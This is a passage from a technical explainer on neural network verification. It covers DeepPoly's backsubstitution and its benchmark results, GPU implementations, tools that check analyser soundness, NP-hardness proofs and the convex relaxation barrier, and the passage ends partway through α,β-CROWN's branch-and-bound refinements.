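Singh and colleagues also give rules for sigmoid and tanh activations and for max-pooling, which takes the largest of several values. They describe the method for layered networks but note that it works unchanged for other architectures whose computation has no loops. This matters for teams because several networks that exchange messages for a fixed number of steps also form a computation without loops.

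### Backsubstitution

DeepPoly still has to calculate l and u for each weighted sum, because the ReLU rule depends on them. It does this by backsubstitution, which replaces each neuron in the sum with that neuron's linear bound, then replaces the neurons in the result, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper bound of every neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every neuron with a negative one. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. Plugging in the numbers already stored for the previous layer would lose the same information that intervals lose.

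The absolute-value network from earlier shows why this helps. When x lies between −1 and 1, the two ReLUs have upper bounds of (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1,$$

because x cancels. This is the true maximum, whereas intervals gave 2. DeepPoly can therefore prove that the output is at most 1.5, which was a false alarm for the interval method.

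### A worked example with two inputs

Singh and colleagues illustrate the full method on a network that classifies an imaginary image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden layers and two outputs, x₁₁ and x₁₂, and the larger output determines the label. The aim is to prove that x₁₁ is larger for every allowed input. DeepPoly works down this table from top to bottom:

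| Node | Definition | Linear bounds | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | exact | −2 | 2 |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | exact | −2 | 2 |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ 0.5x₄ + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | exact | 0 | 3 |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | exact | −2 | 2 |
| x₉ | ReLU(x₇) | x₉ = x₇ | 0 | 3 |
| x₁₀ | ReLU(x₈) | 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ 0.5x₈ + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | exact | 1 | 5.5 |
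| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | exact | 0 | 2 |

The first two ReLUs are unstable. For both, u = 2 and l = −2, so the two areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound. The benefit of backsubstitution first appears at x₇. Since x₅ and x₆ can each be as high as 2, intervals would give an upper bound of 4. Backsubstitution gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_7 = x_5 + x_6 &\le (0.5x_3 + 1) + (0.5x_4 + 1) \\
&= 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 \\
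&= x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.
\end{aligned}
$$

The pixel x₂ cancels because it raises one ReLU's input as much as it lowers the other's. The true maximum of x₇ is 2, so the bound is still loose, but tighter than before.

Since x₇ is never negative, the ReLU after it is always active and adds no further error. The ReLU after x₈ is unstable, so it needs another approximation.

At the output, the separate bounds are not enough. The lowest possible value of x₁₁ is 1 and the highest possible value of x₁₂ is 2, so as far as these numbers go, x₁₂ could be larger. DeepPoly therefore creates one more node for the difference and bounds that directly:

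$$x_{11} - x_{12} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1 \;\ge\; 1.$$

Both outputs contain x₁₀, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, along with its approximation error. The difference is always at least 1, which proves the property. For a classifier with ten labels, DeepPoly bounds the difference between the correct label's output and each of the other nine.

### How much it costs

Backsubstitution takes more computation than any other part of DeepPoly. In a network with L layers of at most w neurons each, bounding one neuron means going back through up to L layers, and at each of them DeepPoly may have to replace w neurons with expressions of w terms. This takes on the order of w²L operations per neuron. There are up to wL neurons, so the whole analysis takes on the order of w³L² operations, as Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network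 Verification on GPUs*. Doubling the width multiplies the number of operations by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. Computing bounds with intervals takes only on the order of w²L operations for the whole network, according to a poster with the same title by Serre, Müller and colleagues.

For an ACAS Xu network, with about 50 ReLUs per layer, the formula gives roughly 4.5 million operations. A modern computer can do these in well under a second, whereas Reluplex needed hours for some properties. This compares only running time, though. DeepPoly's bounds must also be tight enough to prove the property, and Singh and colleagues did not test it on ACAS Xu.

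Users can trade precision for speed by stopping backsubstitution early and substituting the stored numeric bounds, or by running it in full for only some neurons.

### What an "unknown" answer means

Like plain intervals, DeepPoly can fail to prove a property that holds. Serre and colleagues' poster therefore labels a failed proof "possibly non-robust".

For example, suppose the input x of the absolute-value network now ranges from −1 to 2. The first ReLU's input is mostly positive, so DeepPoly gives it the lower bound x. The second ReLU's input, −x, is mostly negative, so its lower bound is 0. The lower bound on the output is then x + 0, which can be as low as −1. The true minimum is 0, and even plain interval bounds would give exactly that. DeepPoly would therefore fail to prove that the output is at least −0.5, even though no counterexample exists.

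In this case, DeepPoly's bounds become exact if it analyses the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 2 separately, because both ReLUs are stable in each range. Singh and colleagues point out that repeatedly dividing the input region in this way would make DeepPoly complete, although the number of pieces can become very large. A different linear relaxation might also help, but no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can avoid loose bounds altogether.

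### The 2019 evaluation

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects). They took the first 100 test images from each and kept those the network classified correctly. They then used DeepPoly to try to prove local robustness to changes of up to ε per pixel.

The main competitor was DeepZ, an earlier tool that uses zonotopes. Some of the results were:

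| Network | Hidden units | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | DeepPoly's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | – |
| MNIST, fully connected, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | at most 15 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | – |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | – |
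| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 50 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 331 s |

A dash in the table means that the paper plots the time but doesn't state it. On the fully connected networks, DeepPoly was several times faster than DeepZ and more precise. Part of the reason is that errors compound. A ReLU with tight bounds on its input is more likely to be stable, and a stable ReLU adds no error to the bounds on later layers. When Singh and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs in two of the MNIST networks, they found fewer with DeepPoly than with DeepZ.

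The results on convolutional networks were more mixed. Each neuron in these networks depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, and DeepZ exploited this better than DeepPoly. On the MNIST network with 34,688 units at ε = 0.1, DeepZ took 5 seconds and DeepPoly took 50. The paper's results also contain a few exceptions to its claim that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. At ε = 0.2 on the same network, for example, DeepZ proved 79 percent of the properties and DeepPoly 78 percent.

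The convolutional networks in the table were also unusually easy to verify because their designers had trained them with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation during training to give the finished network tight bounds. DeepPoly's result on the network with 88,500 units is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on an ordinary network of that size.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

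Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly only with other incomplete tools, not with Reluplex. They wrote that complete verifiers could not handle more than a few hundred hidden units at the time.

### Proving robustness to rotation

The paper also describes the first proof that a network's answer stays the same when an image is rotated by an algorithm that blends neighbouring pixels, as image software does. The proof covers one MNIST image of the digit 3 and the smallest network, which has 610 hidden units. It allows any change of up to 0.001 per pixel, followed by any rotation between −45 and 65 degrees.

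DeepPoly takes a range for each pixel as its input. But ranges wide enough to include every rotated version of the 3 also include a huge number of other images, and the network may well classify some of these differently. Singh and colleagues therefore divided the 110 degrees into 220 half-degree intervals and ran DeepPoly on each. To get tight enough pixel ranges, they had to divide each interval again into 300 parts.

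| Intervals of rotation | Parts per interval | Time to compute pixel ranges | Time for DeepPoly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | not proved |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | not proved |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | not proved |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | proved |

The successful attempt took about eight minutes for one image and one small network. The property had looked unprovable only because the description of the inputs was too coarse. The attempt divided up the range of just one quantity, the rotation angle, and dividing up several at once would multiply the number of cases.

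### DeepPoly on graphics processors

DeepPoly can bound all neurons in a layer at once, because none of them depends on the others. Backsubstituting through a layer then amounts to multiplying two large matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Müller and colleagues used this to build GPUPoly, which computes bounds as precise as DeepPoly's.

General-purpose GPU software was unsuitable, partly because it ran out of memory on networks with about 170,000 neurons. In a convolutional network, most entries in the matrices are zero, so GPUPoly works out which neurons can affect each other and stores only those entries. It also starts with a quick interval analysis and skips backsubstitution for any ReLU that the intervals already show is stable, because more precise bounds on that ReLU's input would change nothing.

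Rounding takes extra care on a GPU because the order of operations can vary. Serre and colleagues give the example of 2<sup>−24</sup> + 1 − 1. In single precision, adding from left to right gives 0, since 2<sup>−24</sup> + 1 rounds to 1, but subtracting the ones first gives 2<sup>−24</sup>. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval and always rounds outwards, as the 2019 version of DeepPoly did. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations, but the proofs hold for any order of additions.

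On an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and standard training, the median time per image fell from 271 seconds on a 14-core processor to 0.27 seconds on a GPU. Across the six networks on which Müller and colleagues compared the CPU and GPU versions, the GPU version's median time was roughly 900 to 68,000 times shorter. The largest speedups were on networks trained with DiffAI, where GPUPoly could skip most of the computation.

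Training made an enormous difference on larger networks as well. Müller and colleagues tested several residual networks, which contain connections that bypass some layers, on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Some had learned from adversarial examples found by a search method called projected gradient descent (PGD), and others had been through DiffAI:

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Median time |
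|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 0.002 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 0.031 | 372 | 268 | 0.017 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 0.031 | 356 | 229 | 0.035 s |

The paper's headline result, in the last row, is a proof for a network of nearly a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds, but this network misclassifies almost two thirds of the images. The two versions of ResNet18 have the same architecture, yet the more accurate one took over 20,000 times longer, even with a perturbation about 16 times smaller. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse, and the number of unstable ReLUs matters much more.

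### Tools that check and generate analysers

Avaljot Singh is the first author of three more recent papers on making analysers like DeepPoly easier to write and trust. Gagandeep Singh, who led the original DeepPoly paper, co-authored all three.

Researchers usually prove by hand that a new analyser is sound, and these proofs are long and easy to get wrong. ProveSound, which Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automates them. Let f be an operation, f<sup>♯</sup> its abstract transformer, and γ(a) the set of values that a description a covers. ProveSound checks that

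$$c \subseteq \gamma(a) \;\Rightarrow\; f(c) \subseteq \gamma(f^\sharp(a))$$

for every description a and every set of values c. In other words, if the description covers all the inputs, the transformer's result must cover all the outputs.

This is hard to check because it has to hold for every possible network. ProveSound uses a "symbolic" network that represents every network fragment the rules could apply to, and passes the resulting formula to an ordinary SMT solver. General-purpose SMT solvers do badly on real networks, but they are useful for checking the rules of an analyser that does better.

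ProveSound needs the analyser to be written in ConstraintFlow, a specialised language in which DeepPoly takes about 20 lines. The version printed in the paper is slightly simpler than the original DeepPoly because it always uses 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU, never x. ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, so it could still miss mistakes in a separate, hand-written implementation.

Neuton closes some of this gap by turning a ConstraintFlow specification into a program that runs on real networks. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, prove that the translation preserves the specification's meaning. They used Neuton to run eight analysers, four of them never run before, on 32 networks. One of the new ones, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them.

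The latest of these tools, Scepter, speeds up the analysis. Much of the work in an analysis depends only on the network's architecture, such as finding which coefficients must be zero. Scepter does this work once and generates a program that users can run again with different weights and inputs. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Scepter ran DeepPoly on average 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly and 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, a widely used library of bounding methods. It was only about twice as fast as auto_LiRPA on the larger networks that both could handle. The proof that Scepter leaves the bounds unchanged assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors.

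Scepter also completed DeepPoly analyses of ResNet50, with 2.9 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. No other DeepPoly implementation in the comparison completed either analysis. However, the perturbations were only 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about one hundredth and one fiftieth of a brightness step. The experiment is good evidence that the calculation fits on one GPU, but not that the bounds would remain useful for perturbations large enough to matter in practice.

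The extra speed may be more valuable for small networks that need many analyses. One benchmark contains 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. Singh and colleagues divided the input region into small pieces and analysed each piece with DeepPoly, allowing 25 seconds per property. This settled 12 of the properties when they ran the analysis with auto_LiRPA, and all 80 when they used Scepter, which processed around six million pieces per second.

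## NP-hardness and the limits of linear relaxations

Reluplex and its successors time out on some networks with a few hundred ReLUs, and DeepPoly sometimes fails to prove properties that are true. Better engineering has reduced both problems, but complexity theory suggests that it can't eliminate them. However, people often overestimate how much the theory implies about any particular network.

### What NP-hard means

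Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with their size. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have fast algorithms.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast algorithm can check. Deciding whether a sudoku grid has a solution is one example, because a completed grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

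Network verification is the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. When there is no counterexample, no known form of proof is always short. This is consistent with the fact that Marabou's proof trees can grow exponentially.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, a fast translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one. Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

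Suppose for now that each network input must be exactly 0 (false) or 1 (true). The translation needs three small components:

- Negation turns x into 1 − x.
- A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, y is 1, and the ReLU keeps it at exactly 1 even when two or three terms are true.
- The output node adds up the clauses. The sum equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

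Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula of four variables and three clauses, here called A, B, C and D:

$$(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } A \text{ or } B \text{ or not } C) \ \text{ and } \ (\text{not } B \text{ or } C \text{ or } D).$$

After simplification, the network computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - A - B - C),\\
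y_2 &= 1 - \max(0,\ A - B + C - 1),\\
y_3 &= 1 - \max(0,\ B - C - D),\\
y &= y_1 + y_2 + y_3,
\end{aligned}
$$

and the formula is satisfiable if y can equal 3.

| A | B | C | D | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first row satisfies the formula, and the second violates the middle clause. The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

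### Two flaws in the original proof

The last row of the table shows why the inputs have to be 0 or 1. When all variables are 0.5, their negations are too, so the terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones. An input specification can't exclude 0.5, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between.

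Katz and colleagues saw this problem and added another component for each input, with a very small number ε:

$$\max(0,\ \varepsilon - x) + \max(0,\ x - 1 + \varepsilon).$$

The NP-hardness proof in the Reluplex paper reduces 3-SAT to verification, using a small gadget network meant to force each input x to within ε of 0 or 1. The proof requires the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the output is 0, which is allowed, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the requirement excludes no input between 0 and 1. The printed construction therefore has a solution for every formula, satisfiable or not, so it doesn't show that verification is NP-hard.

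The repair is to require |x − ½| = ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Two ReLUs are enough to express it:

$$\max(0,\ x - \tfrac12) + \max(0,\ \tfrac12 - x) = \tfrac12.$$

The other flaw is in the argument that verification belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they did not show that, whenever one exists, there is one that can be written with polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use an activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programming algorithm can find a counterexample with that pattern or rule one out in polynomial time. Their argument also fills the gap in the original proof, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has one with a short description.

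Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed, however many inputs and linear nodes the network has, because a verifier can try every activation pattern.

Sälzer and Lange first published both repairs in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), though the theorem itself was never in serious doubt. They note that Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed the first flaw in a slightly different way, in an extended version of their paper, but had not fixed the second.

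### Shallow networks and networks with few inputs

The 2021 paper also proves a stronger result. Verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the specification only limits each input and output separately. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the network computes

$$\sum_{\text{variables}} \left|x - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr),$$

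and the question is whether this can equal v/2 when all inputs are between 0 and 1. The first sum reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each clause that isn't true then subtracts something. The network has 2v + m ReLUs, so the formula above needs 11. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays hard if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

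These reductions need at least one input per variable, so they do not show whether verification is easier for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most w neurons divides its input space into at most about w<sup>hd</sup> regions, on each of which it is linear. For ACAS Xu this bound is 50<sup>30</sup>, or about 10<sup>51</sup>, which is far less than 2<sup>300</sup> but still too many regions to check one by one.

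*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid having d in the exponent of w, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof reduces the problem of finding a clique (a fully connected group) in a graph to the problem of deciding whether a network's output can ever be positive. The number of network inputs depends only on the size of the clique, so even a very large graph can give a network with few inputs.

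The result relies on the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than checking every region.

Depth can also make the problem hard. Froese and colleagues prove that with no limit on the number of layers, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. This matters for closed loops because unrolling one over more time steps produces a deeper network.

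Some questions about small networks are easier. For example, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer and input dimension d ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes about (d + 1)<sup>d</sup> times a polynomial number of steps, which is manageable when d is small.

### What the theorems imply about a trained network

NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no verifier can decide every specification on every network in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a given network. The proofs use networks constructed to encode logic formulas rather than trained ones. Katz and colleagues compare the problem to SAT solving, where solvers often do well despite poor worst-case performance.

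Networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an exact solver with a one-hour limit on digit classifiers that all had two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. One was trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove, and the solver gave a definite answer for every test image at ε = 0.1. Another was trained normally, and the solver left about 41 percent of the images undecided at ε = 0.05. NP-hardness applies equally to both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

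NP-hardness is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify teams of agents. Several networks that interact for a fixed number of steps amount to one larger network, so the problem stays in the same complexity class.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

DeepPoly can run in polynomial time despite the NP-hardness of verification because it is allowed to answer "unknown". NP-hardness does not by itself rule out a fast method whose bounds are never too far off, and some NP-hard problems have such methods. In MAX-CUT, for example, the task is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and a simple, fast algorithm always achieves at least half of the maximum.

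*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) examines whether a fast verifier can guarantee to prove robustness for at least a fixed fraction, such as half or a tenth, of an image's true robustness radius. For a correctly classified image, this radius is the largest perturbation size at which no adversarial example exists. According to *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any constant fraction unless P equals NP. Froese and colleagues also report that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

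These are also worst-case results. A method could still give good bounds on the networks people actually use, but that has to be tested empirically.

### The convex relaxation barrier

DeepPoly encloses each unstable ReLU between one lower and one upper line. The choice of lower line affects the bounds, but for some networks no choice makes them exact.

Take a network that computes the larger of two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1:

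$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

The true maximum is 1. The only unstable ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (a − b + 1)/2. This gives

$$\max(a,b) \;\le\; b + \frac{a - b + 1}{2} = \frac{a + b + 1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5.$$

The lower line doesn't affect the error here, and the upper line is already as low as it can be, so the error of 0.5 remains whatever slopes the verifier chooses. Rewriting the network wouldn't remove it either. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) reports a 2024 proof by Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately.

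The tightest relaxation of a single ReLU is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and both lower lines, 0 and x. Salman and colleagues showed that DeepPoly and many other fast verifiers are special cases of one framework. For ReLU networks, no verifier in this framework can give better bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable ReLU. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

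To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed this best possible bound for real networks. It meant solving separate linear programs for the neurons in each hidden layer, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows results for digit classifiers with 200 ReLUs:

| Training | ε | Errors found | Not proved by exact solver | Not proved by best triangle relaxation | Not proved by fast relaxation |
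|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the best triangle relaxation failed to prove robustness for 26.4 percent of the images, although at most 13.5 percent were truly non-robust. At least about half of these failures were therefore false alarms. The fast relaxation in the last column belongs to the same framework as DeepPoly but is a different method. Replacing it with the best possible relaxation closed some, but less than half, of the gap to the exact solver in each of the first three rows.

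Salman and colleagues also compared the radius each method could prove with the smallest perturbation at which an attack succeeded. For networks not specially trained for verification, that perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the proven radius on ten MNIST images. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which can miss adversarial examples.

The last row of the table is more encouraging, because the barrier may hardly matter if developers train a network with a particular relaxation in mind. In the same experiments, however, networks trained this way to withstand larger perturbations made many more mistakes on unmodified images.

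### How the error grows with depth

Salman and colleagues explain that loose bounds in early layers make the bounds on later layers even looser, and warn that this could be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. They don't measure the effect, but the maximum example shows how severe it can be.

To find the largest of four inputs, a network can take the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results. The relaxation allows each result to be as high as 1.5, so the ReLU at the next level has an input between −1.5 and 1.5. The same calculation as before gives an upper bound of (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25. Each further level multiplies the bound by 1.5:

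| Inputs | Levels | True maximum | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 5.06 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 57.7 |

DeepPoly and the best triangle relaxation give the same bounds here, and their error grows exponentially with depth even though the true output stays between 0 and 1. Errors needn't grow this fast in trained networks, because the weights may shrink them and many of the ReLUs may be stable.

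### Relaxing several neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input. A method can get past it by relating a ReLU's output to the individual values that feed into it. In the example with two inputs, ReLU(a − b) cannot exceed 1 − b, because a is at most 1. Adding this inequality gives an upper bound of b + (1 − b) = 1, which is exact.

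*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities that link ReLUs to their inputs. A fast algorithm based on them gave better results than the best triangle relaxation. The paper also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying the network exactly.

Another approach is to relax several ReLUs jointly. The first such method, k-ReLU, considers up to k unstable ReLUs in a layer at once, so it can encode that two of them are never both large. Li and colleagues rank these multi-neuron relaxations as the tightest of the incomplete methods they compare for ordinary networks. The amount of computation depends on how many inequalities the user allows and can become exponential.

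It was unclear for some time whether a powerful enough multi-neuron relaxation would always give exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that it wouldn't, even if it describes all the ReLUs in each layer jointly and as tightly as any convex set can. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and starts with two ReLUs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).
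\end{aligned}
$$

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but when both values are positive, their sum is at most 1. The true minimum of the output is therefore 1. The relaxation is a convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0.

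Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. Relaxing a fixed number of neighbouring layers together doesn't solve the problem. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

One of the two ways they found to make multi-neuron relaxations exact is to rewrite the network with extra ReLUs that don't change what it computes. This doesn't work in general for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. It needs only polynomially many extra ReLUs, but unless P equals NP, either the rewriting or the relaxation must sometimes be slow to compute. For the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, though, a much weaker relaxation is enough, and the number of ReLUs it must treat jointly doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

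The other way is to divide the input region into pieces and relax the network separately over each one. Multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces for exact bounds than single-neuron ones, but computing the bounds for each piece takes longer.

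## Branch and bound, and what single-network verifiers handle in 2026

Fixing the state of every ReLU removes all relaxation error, but a network with n ReLUs can have 2<sup>n</sup> cases to check. The leading verifiers compute DeepPoly-style bounds first and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. This method, called branch and bound, combines exact search with over-approximation.

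### The basic loop

Suppose a verifier has to prove that an output y is positive for every allowed input.

1. It computes a lower bound on y over the whole input region. If the bound is positive, the property holds.
2. If not, it looks for a counterexample, for instance by following the network's gradient towards lower values of y.
3. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two. Either one part assumes that a certain ReLU is active and the other that it is inactive, or each part gets half the range of one input.
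4. It repeats these steps on each part and discards any part with a positive lower bound.

The property holds once no parts remain. Reluplex also splits on ReLUs, but it checks each case with simplex, one pivot at a time. A GPU can efficiently compute linear bounds for many parts at once.

α,β-CROWN, from a team now led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the most successful tool of this kind. It came first in the field's annual competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In Ladner and colleagues, its developers list optimised slopes, split constraints inside the bounds, and cutting planes as its main additions to the basic loop.

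### Optimised slopes

DeepPoly's fixed rule sets the slope λ of each unstable ReLU's lower bound λx to 0 or 1, but the best slope depends on the property and can be any value from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each one in the direction that raises the final bound. It also tunes the bounds on hidden layers this way.

The earlier network for max(a, b), with a and b between 0 and 1, shows the benefit. Suppose the aim is to prove that max(a, b) is never less than a. The difference is

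$$y = \max(a,b) - a = b - a + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)(b-a) \;\ge\; -(1-\lambda).$$

The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so DeepPoly sets λ = 0 and gets a lower bound of −1. Raising λ to 1 gives a bound of 0, which proves the property without any splits. An optimiser that stops early or gets stuck still returns a sound bound, because every slope it tries is valid.

### Carrying splits into the bounds

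Adjusting the slopes can't tighten every loose bound. It doesn't improve the upper bound of 1.5 on max(a, b), but splitting on the ReLU lowers that bound to 1. The network computes a when the ReLU is active and b when it is inactive, and neither exceeds 1.

However, a split adds a condition such as a ≤ b, and simple linear bounds can't take it into account because they are computed over the full range of each input. In the inactive case, y is b − a. This can't be negative when a ≤ b, but its lowest value over the full ranges of a and b is −1.

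The solution is to add a multiple of the condition to the bound. Since a − b is never positive in this case, adding β(a − b) for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

$$y \;\ge\; (b-a) + \beta(a-b) = (1-\beta)(b-a).$$

With β = 1 the bound is 0, as it should be. In a larger network, each split has its own β, and the verifier tunes the βs together with the slopes, so it does not have to solve a linear program for every part.

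### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes some of a relaxation's false solutions and keeps all the true ones. α,β-CROWN can derive such inequalities from parts of the problem that it has already settled, a technique that its developers introduced in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A rule of the kind that PICID learns, such as "ReLU 12 can't be active while ReLU 40 is inactive", then becomes an inequality. If z is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, it reads

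$$z_{12} \le z_{40},$$

which the verifier can add to its other subproblems.

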